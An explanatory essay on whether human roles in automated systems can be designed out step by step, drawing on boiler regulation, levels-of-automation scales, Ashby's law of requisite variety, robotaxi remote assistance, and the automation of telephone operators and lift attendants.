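# Can human roles in automated systems be designed out step by step?

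## What does it mean to design a human out of a control loop?

FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Most automated systems still need people to do things like watch screens, clear jams, approve occasional payments or repair pumps. Designing such a person out means changing the system so that a machine does the task or the task no longer arises. Engineers usually do this in steps, fixing whatever failed last time. This stepwise change is called adaptation, whether it alters the machine, its surroundings or its interfaces. How far adaptation can go depends a good deal on what counts as a person still being involved, so the definitions have to come first.

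A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a system senses its state, decides what to do and acts. Each action changes the state that the system senses next. A heating boiler has one of the simplest loops.

### One boiler, three arrangements

In a hospital heated by a coal-fired boiler, a stoker reads the water temperature, judges that the wards will be cold by evening, and shovels in more coal. Half an hour later he reads the gauge again. He does all the sensing, deciding and acting in the control loop.

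The next version of the boiler burns gas instead of coal and has a thermostat. The caretaker sets a target, such as 80 °C with a margin of two degrees, and the thermostat opens the gas valve when the water falls below 78 °C and closes it above 82 °C without him. If the water gets dangerously hot, a separate limiter cuts off the gas and the boiler "locks out", meaning it stays off until somebody resets it. The caretaker looks in once a day and comes down when the alarm rings. Gas arrives through a pipe, so the boiler needs neither shovelling nor a mechanical stoker. This is a small case of envelopment, which means reshaping surroundings so that a machine of limited ability can work in them.

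In the last arrangement, nobody in the hospital tends the boiler. An electronic controller sends its readings to a monitoring centre in another town, where one person watches dozens of sites.

British practice includes all of these arrangements. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Hot Water Boilers* (2020), which covers industrial boilers, calls for a competent operator within sight and earshot of the alarms when the controls are very basic or the boiler is in a vulnerable state such as start-up. Plants burning solid fuel also commonly work this way. For the hotter class of boiler, whose safety cut-out is set above 110 °C, the operator may be elsewhere if the boiler reliably shuts itself down on a fault, but should ideally be able to reach it within four hours and should visit at least every 72 hours. With remote monitoring, the 72-hour visit is still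 required, and a trained person in a control room or a contracted centre watches the alarms and calls the operator out. *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported a significant increase in unmanned boilers and attributed it mainly to more reliable electronic controls.

### Six roles

The human in the boiler's control loop has at least six jobs, which are taken over at different times. One is dealing with exceptions, which are cases that the automation cannot handle and passes to a person.

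| Role | Coal and a stoker | Thermostat and a caretaker | Remote monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Stoker | Gas valve | Gas valve |
| Deciding when to fire | Stoker | Thermostat | Electronic controller |
| Monitoring | Stoker | Caretaker, on visits | Controller, and a person at the centre |
| Handling exceptions | Stoker | Limiter stops the boiler; caretaker resets it | Controller stops the boiler; a visiting operator resets it |
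| Maintaining and redesigning | Stoker, fitters, boilermaker | Caretaker, service engineer, manufacturer | Contractors, manufacturer |
| Setting goals and answering for results | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |

Machines took over acting and deciding early and completely. Handling exceptions is now split between machines and people. The machine does the stopping, but under the Combustion Engineering Association's guidance nobody may reset a hot water boiler after a lockout unless a competent operator is present, and people who only watch alarms may not reset one at all. Responsibility, in the bottom row, hasn't moved. The guidance states that overall legal responsibility "cannot be contracted out", even if the owner hires contractors to do the work.

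A person can therefore be responsible for a system while doing little work on it. The US National Research Council's report *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Counting tasks would suggest that such an operator had almost been removed from the system, but a lawyer would still consider him central to it.

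Maintenance is easy to overlook because it happens when the loop isn't running. The Combustion Engineering Association says that low-temperature heating systems may need no trained operator, but that maintaining them does require trained people. A 2025 bill in the Washington State Legislature quotes the US boiler inspectors' national board as saying that "A boiler can fail regardless of its level of automation". Inspectors have an interest in saying so, but there is a mechanical reason to believe it. A cut-out that protects against low water depends on a probe, which can foul.

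An enclosing loop is a slower loop that maintains, redesigns or sets goals for another loop. For example, a service engineer tests the limiter (senses), judges that it is sluggish (decides) and replaces it (acts). The manufacturer does something similar over years, using fault reports to detect problems. The burner's loop takes minutes, the engineer's takes days or months, and the hospital may reconsider its target temperature once a winter. "Out of the loop" is therefore unclear unless the loop is specified, because a person can be absent from the burner's loop but indispensable to one that encloses it.

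### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms are associated with a debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called a robot "human-in-the-loop" if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, "human-on-the-loop" if it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and "human-out-of-the-loop" if it needs no human input or interaction. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) defines the terms more generally as direct human involvement in a process, human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and no human at all. For the boiler, a person who makes or approves each decision is in the loop, one who watches and can step in is on it, and one who does neither is out of it.

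The phrase "can step in" matters most, because someone who sees the readings but cannot stop the burner is only a spectator. Wording published by the Massachusetts Legislature to amend the state's boiler law allows "noncontinuous attendance" only with a remote station that can shut the boiler down. Institutions also draw the boundary between supervised and autonomous systems in different places. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that a US Defense Department directive counts human-supervised weapons among "autonomous weapon systems", so the same machine, with the same person watching it, can be classed as autonomous in one document and supervised in another.

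A finer instrument is older than the weapons debate. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles when they proposed ten levels of automation. Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations*, print a later wording of the scale, which compresses to this:

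- Level 1: the computer gives no help.
- Levels 2 to 4: it offers all the options, then a few, then one.
- Level 5: it carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- Level 6: it allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
- Levels 7 to 9: it acts first and informs the human afterwards, at level 7 always, at level 8 if asked, at level 9 if it sees fit.
- Level 10: it decides everything and ignores the human.

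At level 5 a person is in the loop, at level 6 on it, and at level 10 out of it. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place because they specify what the person is told but not whether the person can still intervene.

The scale gives a single number to a system in which several roles change separately. The hospital's thermostat fires the burner without human approval or notification, which is level 10, but after a lockout the same boiler is close to level 1. When the hospital replaces its caretaker with a monitoring centre, the level for firing the burner stays the same, although a job at the hospital has gone and a new one has been created in a different town. Sheridan himself helped to address this problem when Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, implementing the action), each with its own level.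 The division matters in practice. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload (1999)*, an experiment on a simulated control task, found that the effects of automation depended on which part of the task the machine took over.

Four dials are better than one, but they all describe work inside the loop and leave out who repairs the system, who redesigns it and who answers for it. Mackeprang and colleagues report a deeper complaint from the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who say that lists of levels encourage designers to picture a fixed workflow in which a machine takes a person's place, when real workflows change. Parasuraman and colleagues accept the point and write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The remote boiler is a small example. Its link to the monitoring centre can fail, which the stoker never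 had to deal with, and the British guidance requires an alarm for that failure.

### Removing a role and moving it

If the hospital dismisses its caretaker and a contractor hires someone to watch the same boiler on a screen, the role has moved, even though it no longer appears on the hospital's payroll. A role can move to another place, another time, or another employer.

Work that moves in time is the hardest to spot, because it may be done years before the boiler runs. Whoever writes the shutdown logic makes in advance some of the decisions that the stoker made on the spot. Dawes (2013), drawing on the psychologist James Reason, describes automation as shifting human error from the operator to the people who design, maintain and supervise the system. Work that moves between employers is easier to spot. FacilitiesNet's *How Boiler Room Technology Has Evolved*, a trade article, describes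 a workforce that has split into operators who mostly monitor and specialist technicians who handle advanced diagnostics, controls and burner tuning.

Real cases tend to combine removing human work with moving it to other people. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Statement of Need and Reasonableness* describes an option to let licensed engineers monitor high-pressure boilers of 51 to 500 horsepower remotely in unoccupied plants. The department expected owners to save on wages, since a remote engineer would probably earn a different rate and a plant might need fewer engineers. But some of the engineer's attendance would be replaced by work for inspectors and contractors. The option required a second inspection every year, with the boiler running, and the department noted that water treatment companies might have to set up additional programmes.

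A less conspicuous change in the same package comes closer to actually removing the human. For boilers between 30 and 50 horsepower, the engineer would check once every 24 hours instead of every two. This would eliminate eleven of every twelve checks, leaving only the boiler's own safety devices in their place, which the owner already had to test on a schedule. The rules for the largest plants hardly changed. The text in force in September 2024, as reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, still requires constant attendance in plants above 500 horsepower outside the remote programme. If duplicate safety controls are fitted, the engineer may leave the boiler room for up to 30 minutes but must stay within 500 feet.

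Counting the human work in every enclosing loop and at every employer, before and after the change, shows whether that work was removed or only relocated. Relocation can still be very valuable, since one person watching forty boilers costs far less than forty caretakers, but it isn't evidence that a boiler can run without a person.

### Three claims

The claim that humans can be designed out of automated systems may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

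**The local claim** is that some roles in some systems can be designed out. One case is enough to prove it, provided that a machine has taken over the role or the role no longer arises, that no one does the work elsewhere, and that this has held for long enough to include some faults. The stoker's shovelling is such a case. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that every role that seems to have been removed has only moved elsewhere, which looks hopeless. Which other roles can be designed out remains an open question.

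**The general claim** is that for any given system, and any role in it, some series of adaptations would remove that role. No number of boilers proves this. Support would come from roles that experts had called irreplaceable disappearing in systems of very different kinds, and from exceptions that grow rarer with each adaptation without new sorts arriving to replace them. Evidence against it would be a role that survives repeated, well-funded attempts, preferably with an explanation of why. The systems researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods offer such an explanation, in a passage that the engineering blog Kitchen Soap quotes at length. Designers should attempt full automation, they write, only when they can "anticipate every possible condition and contingency", and they doubt whether such cases exist. What designers leave to people once they have automated everything they could is the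 residual role. On Hollnagel and Woods's account it collects chores too cheap or too infrequent to be worth automating, together with problems too rare or irregular for the designers to have imagined. (The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people left with such a remainder become worse at it.)

One reply is that the boiler's limiter cuts the gas whatever the cause of the overheating. A safe stop, a state that the machine can reach unaided and stay in without causing harm, covers contingencies that nobody listed. But a boiler that has stopped safely is not heating the hospital. The Combustion Engineering Association says that even plants with the highest level of automation may need full manning, partly to secure the hot water supply. Whether the general claim holds here depends on whether it covers only safety or continued service as well, and its defenders ought to specify which.

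They should also say whether "can" means technically possible, legally permitted or economical. Minnesota's 500-horsepower threshold is a legal requirement, and a caretaker who stays because his wage is lower than the price of a sensor stays for economic reasons. Neither example shows that removing the human is technically impossible.

**The total claim** is that all roles can go, including those of building, repairing and directing the systems. It does not follow from the general claim. Any one guard on a rota can take the night off if another stands in, but it doesn't follow that they can all take the same night off. Each role in each system might be removable only because people in some enclosing loop pick up the work. Supporting the total claim would require a set of loops that maintain, rebuild and direct one another for years with nobody attending to any of them. The case against it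 would be a role that cannot be removed even in principle. The obvious candidate is the bottom row of the boiler table, since it would be strange to call a heating system a success if nobody chose its purpose or answered for it. Without either kind of evidence, the best available measure is the number of human hours behind each unit of output, counted across all the enclosing loops. If those hours kept falling towards zero, that would favour the claim. If they levelled off, that would count against it, though not decisively, since the remaining people might be there only because their labour is cheap or the law requires them.

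## How do changes to the machine, its surroundings and its interfaces remove a role?

A machine needs fewer hours of human work when it can handle more variation, or when its surroundings are changed so that it meets less. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in 1960 that "we can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism." Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes this line and adds his own example. The early explorers of the American West crossed rough ground on foot, climbing, wading and stepping over logs. A steam locomotive can do none of this. Once enough people were moving west to pay for track, railway companies laid it, which removed nearly all the variation in the ground and let a fast, powerful but inflexible machine make the trip.

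A train needs a clear track, so a fallen tree that a walker would hardly notice can stop it. Langlois argues that, in general, the higher the throughput of a production system, the more a small irregularity can disrupt it. Assembly lines of Henry Ford's kind therefore need maintenance crews, toolmakers, inspectors and schedulers around them. He concludes that designers can never eliminate variation and can at best push it "up the hierarchy" to more adaptable people. His examples support a weaker claim, that simplifying the surroundings of one loop tends to create work in the loops that enclose it. The new work is worth counting, but the examples don't prove that it must be as large as the old work or that it can't shrink in turn.

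### Nine jars and three lids

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby put Simon's choice into numbers with what he called the law of requisite variety. "Variety" here means the number of different kinds of something.

Suppose a machine closes jars of nine sizes with lids of only three sizes. A given lid fits each size of jar differently. The best plan is to make the lids fit jar sizes 2, 5 and 8, so that every jar gets a lid that is one size too small, exactly right or one size too large. With nine sizes of jar and three sizes of lid, no way of assigning the lids can give fewer than three kinds of fit.

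The argument is the same for bigger numbers. If 1,000 kinds of disturbance meet a machine with 100 responses, at least one response has to serve ten or more kinds. If a response never gives the same result for two different disturbances, those ten kinds produce ten different outcomes. So ten outcomes is the best that any design can achieve without changing the numbers. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

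V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, measured as logarithms so that division becomes subtraction. In base ten, the example becomes 3 − 2 = 1, and a logarithm of 1 means ten outcomes. K is buffering, which is anything that absorbs differences without a response. For example, a rubber seal that tolerates a lid one size too large or too small lets three lids close all nine jars.

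Without the seal, somebody stands at the end of the line and deals with the jars that didn't close. She supplies the responses that the machine lacks. A designer can remove her role by adding six sizes of lid, by buying jars in only three sizes, or by fitting seals. In the larger example, getting down to one outcome without any buffering means adding 900 responses, removing 900 kinds of disturbance, or meeting somewhere in between. Which mixture is cheapest varies from case to case. (Simon expected comparative advantage, more than any limit on what machines can do, to settle which tasks people kept.)

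Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the stronger form of the law that people often quote, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, because that form leaves out K. A bacterium looking for food copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly. The page also notes that the variety of disturbances a system might meet is unlimited. If so, no finite list of specific responses will be enough, and a designer who wants no human to fall back on has to find responses, such as the boiler's limiter, that work for whole classes of disturbance, including ones nobody has listed.

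The law is also limited because it covers only the number of kinds of outcome, not how often each occurs or how bad it is. Ten outcomes may all be acceptable, such as water temperatures between 78 °C and 82 °C, or nine may be harmless and the tenth fatal.

### Envelopes and operating limits

Buying jars in three sizes is a small example of envelopment. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, took the word from robotics, where an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. One of his examples is the dishwasher, which sprays water inside a closed box that keeps everything else out. It cleans a plate without recognising or gripping it. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, compares the dishwasher with a humanoid robot told to wash the dishes in somebody's kitchen. The robot might scour a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

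An envelope removes the roles inside it, but others collect at its edge. Somebody still has to scrape the plates, carry them to the dishwasher and put them away afterwards. In a 1921 passage that Langlois quotes, the economist Frank Knight wrote that a machine tender's job is to bring a process to the point where it is uniform enough for the machine to "take hold of it", or to take the machine's uniform output and send it on to different uses.

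Roads are a harder test of changing the surroundings. Floridi wrote in 2011 that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because they had gained anything like human intelligence. Robbins worked out that a fully enveloped road would need signs and lane markings that emit signals, only driverless cars, and no pedestrians or cyclists. A driverless metro comes close to this, since nothing else uses its track. City streets do not, yet robotaxis now work on them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives over four million miles a week. A large commercial service therefore did not need a fully enveloped road, and most of the progress there seems to have come from giving the machine more responses instead.

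Robotaxi companies still limit the disturbances by choosing where to drive. Vehicle engineers call the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work its "operational design domain". It might specify certain streets, speeds, weather and hours of the day. Envelopment changes the surroundings to suit the machine, whereas an operational design domain keeps the machine out of unsuitable surroundings. In Ashby's terms, both reduce the variety of disturbances, but an operational design domain leaves the human role in place for the conditions it excludes. Laying railway track removes the problem of rough ground for every train that follows, but if a robotaxi company excludes snow, people who need to travel in it still have to find a human driver or drive themselves.

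The boundary of the domain also creates exceptions. Fog can arrive halfway through a trip, so the vehicle has to detect that it is leaving its domain and respond appropriately. Companies also want to grow, and each new city or kind of weather brings back some of the variety that the original limits kept out. A machine that had almost stopped needing help may then need it again.

Floridi uses envelopment to explain why limited machines succeed, while Robbins uses it to explain when opaque ones are acceptable. People often want a human to check an algorithm's decisions because nobody can say how it reaches them. Robbins thinks this opacity matters less if we know the machine's training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries. He thinks a program that sorts photographs of moles into malignant and harmless meets this test, even though nobody can explain how it decides. A machine with rotating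 blades and an unknown decision procedure is acceptable only somewhere like the protected arena of a robot-fighting show. If he is right, a well-defined envelope can remove the supervisor's role as well as the operator's. But his test is hard to pass on an open road, where he says the inputs could be almost anything.

Both philosophers worry about who has to adapt. Floridi warns that people may have to adjust to their machines because nothing else works, and Robbins adds that an envelope can be unethical. His example is a public that pays for machine-readable roads while the roads used by people who can't afford a driverless car deteriorate. If pedestrians also have to walk further so that a vehicle needs no driver, the driver's hours come off the payroll, but nobody counts the pedestrians' extra time.

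### Changing what passes between people and machines

Some roles exist only because information from the world comes in a different format from the one the machine uses. Langlois, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, describes people in these roles as buffers who turn complicated information into the routine kind that a productive system can use. A professor reads an essay and gives it a letter grade that the registrar's office can process. A physician turns symptoms and readings into a diagnosis that nurses and pharmacists can act on.

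A designer can remove a role like this by getting the information to arrive in usable form. The telephone dial let callers send digits to a switch instead of speaking to an operator, and interfaces built for AI agents have a similar purpose. On the enveloped road that Robbins describes, a stop sign broadcasts a signal, so a car can detect it even when mud or heavy fog hides it from the camera. This works only to the extent that somebody has settled beforehand what the information means, as with a dialed digit, which means the same thing on every call. Submitting an essay in a tidier file doesn't make it easy to grade, because someone still has to interpret what it says.

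Other interface changes keep the person's role but make the job quicker. A stuck vehicle can send a remote helper a proposed way out, rather than a video feed and a request for help, and the helper can approve the proposal with one click. Each helper can then look after more vehicles.

### From exception to fix

Designers seldom know in advance which disturbances will matter. They find out from exceptions, and the usual way to remove a role is a cycle that uses up the exceptions one kind at a time. Robotaxis and driverless trucks provide a current example. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to companies in the business, asking about the staff who help their vehicles from a distance. The replies that his office published include Aurora (2026), from a developer of driverless trucks, and a letter in which the robotaxi company Motional describes the cycle fairly fully:

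1. An exception occurs. A car arrives at a pick-up area with unfamiliar traffic controls, recognises that it is unsure, comes to a stop and sends a request with a plan of its own.
2. A person resolves it. The remote agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car carries it out only if its own sensors show that the move is safe.
3. The company logs the case, so that a record exists of the situation and of what the person advised.
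4. Engineers change something. At Motional, the plans that people reviewed can become training data for the driving software.
5. If the change works, that kind of exception becomes rarer, and the next most common kind moves to the top of the list.

Besides retraining the software, an owner can change the machine, its surroundings or its interfaces. Suppose a boiler keeps locking out because scale fouls the probe that senses low water. The owner could change the machine by fitting a probe that resists fouling, or change the surroundings by treating the water so that less scale forms. The owner could also change the interface by having the probe signal its own condition, so that a technician cleans it on the next routine visit. The probe would still need cleaning, but a planned visit would replace an urgent call-out.

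Some cycles improve the helper. May Mobility, whose letter appears with Aurora's, reviews sessions that its remote agents could have handled better, turns them into simulations and trains the agents on them. That is sensible, but repeating it won't remove the agents' role.

Motional's letter doesn't give enough information to tell how well the cycle works. It reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, thanks to better lane changing and other ways of avoiding things. These figures are shares of the interactions, not rates, so they don't show whether the cars need less help overall. For example, 100 requests over some distance in 2022 would have included about 90 for obstacles. If the other ten stayed at ten, the obstacle requests must have fallen to fewer than one, and the total to about 11. If the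 total stayed at 100, the other requests must have risen from 10 to 94, and the cars would need as much help as before, but with other things. The truth may well be nearer the first case.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote staff intervene, according to Senator Markey's summary, reported in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo told him that improvements had "materially reduced" its vehicles' requests per mile, but gave no numbers. Aurora said that the frequency varies, and May Mobility called the figure confidential. Even a disclosed count would need careful interpretation, because Waymo's vehicles sometimes ask for advice when they could confidently proceed without it, and the company says that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

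The cycle has two limits regardless of the data. First, each fix usually removes only a fraction of the remaining exceptions. If every round removed 30% of them, seven rounds would cut the rate more than tenfold, but no number of rounds would bring it to zero. Second, the cycle is itself an enclosing loop, staffed by the people who review the logs and write the software, and a falling exception rate doesn't show whether their number is falling too.

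### How many people the remaining exceptions need

The average number of people busy helping a fleet is the number of vehicles times the minutes of help per request, divided by the minutes between each vehicle's requests. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each need three minutes of help every two hours. Then 1,000 × 3 ÷ 120 = 25 people are busy. If engineers cut the frequency of requests to a tenth, the average drops to 2.5. If the company then puts ten times as many vehicles on the road, the average returns to 25.

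Requests don't arrive evenly, so the company needs more agents than average demand would require. The table shows how many agents would be enough 95% of the time, assuming requests arrive independently. The last column multiplies that number by four, for reasons explained below.

| Vehicles | Each needs 3 minutes of help every | Busy on average | Enough 95% of the time | Full-time posts for day-and-night cover |
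|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 25 | 33 | 132 |
| 1,000 | 20 hours | 2.5 | 5 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 20 hours | 25 | 33 | 132 |
| 100 | 20 hours | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

A tenfold improvement cuts the staff less than sevenfold, from 33 to 5, because a small team needs proportionally more slack. If a power cut disables the traffic lights across half a city, the requests won't be independent and all of these figures will be too low.

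Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles in its fleet. Although this is close to the 40 vehicles per busy person in the first row, it doesn't show that Waymo's cars need three minutes of help every two hours, because an agent on duty may be idle and not every car is on the road. Rides per hour of agent time is a better measure. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet gives over 400,000 rides a week, so there are about 34 rides for each agent hour. This counts only part of the human work, since Waymo, in its letter to Markey, calls these agents a relatively small portion of the staff who support the fleet.

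The number of people returns to 25 in the third row, but each vehicle now uses a tenth of the human time it used to. A company with a growing fleet may therefore employ as many helpers as ever, even though each vehicle needs less help. Pin-making has followed the same course for two centuries, according to figures collected by Langlois. In Adam Smith's day, ten men made about 48,000 pins a day. By Marx's time, one woman or girl could mind four machines, which together made almost 600,000. By 1980, one person could mind 24 machines and make about six million. Although a person still minded the machines, the labour needed to make a pin had fallen more than a thousandfold.

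### The last post and the safe stop

Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, four days one week and three the next, which averages 42 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so four people supply exactly enough hours to staff one workstation day and night, if nobody goes on holiday or falls ill. Even then there would be gaps, because Aurora tells its specialists to leave the workstation entirely during breaks.

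This means staffing doesn't fall smoothly to zero as requests for help become rarer. Suppose ten vehicles each need three minutes of help every 20 hours. Together they make 12 requests a day, which is 36 minutes of work. If each request has to be answered at once, someone always has to be on duty, and the company needs four posts to provide that cover. Cutting requests by another factor of ten would reduce the work to under four minutes a day, but the company would still need four posts. It can spread the cost by having the same operator cover more vehicles, but making exceptions rarer won't remove the last operator as long as they sometimes happen and somebody has to be ready for them.

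A machine that can wait safely for help doesn't need a person on constant standby. If a vehicle in difficulty can reach a safe stop unaided and stay there for an hour, the helper can be doing something else when the request comes in. If it can stay there until morning, nobody needs to work nights. British boiler guidance similarly allows an operator to be hours away from a boiler that shuts itself down. In both cases, the machine puts itself in a safe state when something fails, and a person gets it going again later.

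The vehicle companies say they already design this way. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if no specialist answers for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional says its cars move to a safe position or come to a controlled stop if they lose their connection. If an agent can't solve a problem remotely, the car waits while the company sends someone out. The companies' own accounts suggest that remote staff mainly keep the service running, since a vehicle that can always stop safely needs a helper only to start moving again.

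A safe stop has to meet several conditions, which can fail separately. The machine has to detect that something is wrong, which it may not do if the fault is in its sensors or decision-making. It needs enough working parts to reach the stopping place, and that place has to be safe to wait in. A live lane of a fast road isn't safe, so Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped there to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. The company says it has never used the tool outside training. An aircraft in flight has nowhere to stop, so it has to carry its fallback with it. Even where one waiting vehicle would be harmless, 500 in the same streets can be a serious nuisance.

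When a safe stop meets these conditions, it answers Ashby's problem with a single response. A jar-closing machine needs a different lid for each size of jar because the same lid gives a different result on each size. Stopping gives the same result, a stationary vehicle, whether the cause is a burst pipe, a street parade or something no engineer has thought of. But a fleet that stops for everything does no work, although it is safe, like a boiler that has locked out.

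The other way to remove the last staffed seat is to have another machine give the help. A standby controller can take over from one that has failed, and a larger AI model in a data centre could in principle answer a vehicle's requests in place of an agent. A helper machine that settles nine requests in ten reduces staffing needs as much as making exceptions ten times rarer. The company still needs its four posts if a person must answer the tenth request at once, but not if the vehicle can wait by the roadside until the morning shift.

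## Where has a human role been removed completely, and what did it take?

Telephone exchanges, passenger lifts and some metro lines once needed a person at the controls for every call or journey, but now run without one. Of the three, telephone exchanges took the longest to automate and are the best documented.

### The telephone operator

A telephone caller in 1910 usually told an operator whom they wanted to reach. The operator, most often a young woman, plugged a cord into the right socket on her switchboard or, in a big exchange, passed the request to a colleague at another board. At busy times she might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour.

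Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to connect telephone calls without an operator in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was a competitor's wife and was diverting his calls. In the later dial version, each digit sends electrical pulses down the line, and these move a series of switches until the circuit reaches the right telephone. AT&T, whose regional Bell companies came to provide most American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. AT&T replaced its last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, on 4 June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) ask in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* why it took nearly a century to automate this one function.

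Telephone operators were hard to replace partly because the early machines weren't good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced no real savings, and mechanical switching didn't match the operators' speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. Even a good switch couldn't replace operators on its own, because the business also relied on them to time calls, write the tickets used to prepare bills, look up numbers, help in emergencies and sort out bad lines.

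Even telephone numbers depended on an operator. In cities with several exchanges, callers gave her the name of an exchange and four digits, but they couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T solved this by putting letters next to the digits. Someone who wanted Main 2170 could dial M, A and I, which are 6, 2 and 4, then 2170.

The other changes were less ingenious but more expensive. Customers needed new telephones and new directories. The companies had to rewire exchanges, sometimps put up new buildings, and install equipment to pass calls between automatic and manual exchanges. Other workers took over timing calls and writing tickets. People learned to dial from newspapers, radio, cinema announcements and live demonstrations, and some resented it. The companies also replaced wages with a large investment in equipment, and they needed a regulator's approval to change their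 prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", meaning one that many other activities depend on, and they built a model of it that matters for anyone hoping to automate step by step. In the model, an activity such as billing combines a task of its own with the shared task of switching. Automating either task saves α/2. Doing both the same way, by hand or by machine, saves a further β because the two then fit together. The cost of the activity is therefore

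g = 1 − (α/2)m − βf

where m is the number of tasks automated (0, 1 or 2), and f is 1 if the two tasks match and 0 if they don't. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 by hand, 0.90 if only switching is automatic, and 0.65 if both tasks are. The first step leaves the company worse off even if the machine is free, although the two steps together are well worth taking. This happens whenever β is greater than α/2.

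These values are invented, and the paper doesn't estimate the real ones, but the model shows how adaptation can stall when each step, taken alone, makes things worse. AT&T got around this by changing many things together. Most of the towns in the study were small enough to switch to dial all at once, after the company had handed out telephones and directories and taught people to use them.

### Why the big cities went first

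A network of n telephones has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 telephones has about 500,000 and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. Operators in big cities had to reach more sockets, learn more exchange names and route calls through more intermediate boards. AT&T also feared running out of operators. An internal memo of 1930 warned that, if growth continued, the company would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years.

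National figures don't show manual switching becoming less efficient. The industry employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 and 12.0 in 1917, two years before Norfolk converted to dial. Manual switching may have become less efficient only in large cities, which would fit the order in which cities converted. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly converted, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Santa Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it finally converted.

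AT&T's records contain no complete list of these changeovers, so the two economists compiled one. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages from 1917 to 1940 and added a company list covering the larger cities, which gave them 688 cities with dial service by April 1940. They counted telephone workers by occupation in the full US censuses from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which changed over before the 1940 census. It compares how a city's workforce changed after dialling arrived with how the workforce changed over the same years in cities that didn't yet have it. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, which is questionable because bigger cities went first, so the study adjusts for population and for trends within each state.

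By this method, a changeover cut the number of operators by about 36%. A working version of the paper gives nearly 50%, but its coefficient of −0.443 is on a logarithmic scale, which implies a fall of about 36% (e^−0.443 is 0.64). The number of electrical engineers rose by about 14%, clerks by 11%, managers by 9% and mechanics by 7%, all from low starting points. Total telephone employment still fell by about 23%. Automation created work in the enclosing loops, as Langlois would expect, but much less than it removed.

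The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Their average age rose by about a year and a half, which suggests that these calls needed more experience. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that women who were operators when the work was automated were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working a decade later, although later generations of young women found other jobs.

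### The lift attendant

An early lift attendant started the car, judged when to stop it so that its floor was level with the landing, worked the doors, and watched for people trying to jump in at the last moment. Engineers took over these tasks one at a time. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, traces the steps through patents and advertisements:

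- In 1891 Andrew Coyle designed a car with one button for each floor. A metal band moved in step with the car and cut the circuit when it reached the chosen floor.
- In 1895 Cyprien Mailloux patented a lift that would not run unless every landing door was closed. An arrow showed waiting passengers which door somebody had left open, and they could sound an alarm on that floor.
- By the early 1920s fast lifts had automatic levelling, in which a second, slower motor brings the car exactly to the landing.
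- In 1925 the manufacturer Otis applied for a patent on a system that remembers every call, stops for passengers going the same way, and sends only one car to each.

The doors were the last part to be automated. In the 1920s, passengers using the self-service version of the Otis system still had to open and close the doors by hand, even though power doors were available on lifts with attendants. Gray suggests that the power doors of the time may have been too crude to use without an attendant. A later Otis advertisement in The Hong Kong & Far East Builder describes what had been missing, a sensor that reverses the doors whenever it detects somebody in the doorway.

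Some owners removed the elevator attendant for only part of the day. Under "dual control", an attendant drove the car during the morning, noon and evening rushes, and it ran automatically at quieter times. This differs from automation that handles routine work and needs a person for rare events, because the owner knew in advance when the attendant would be needed.

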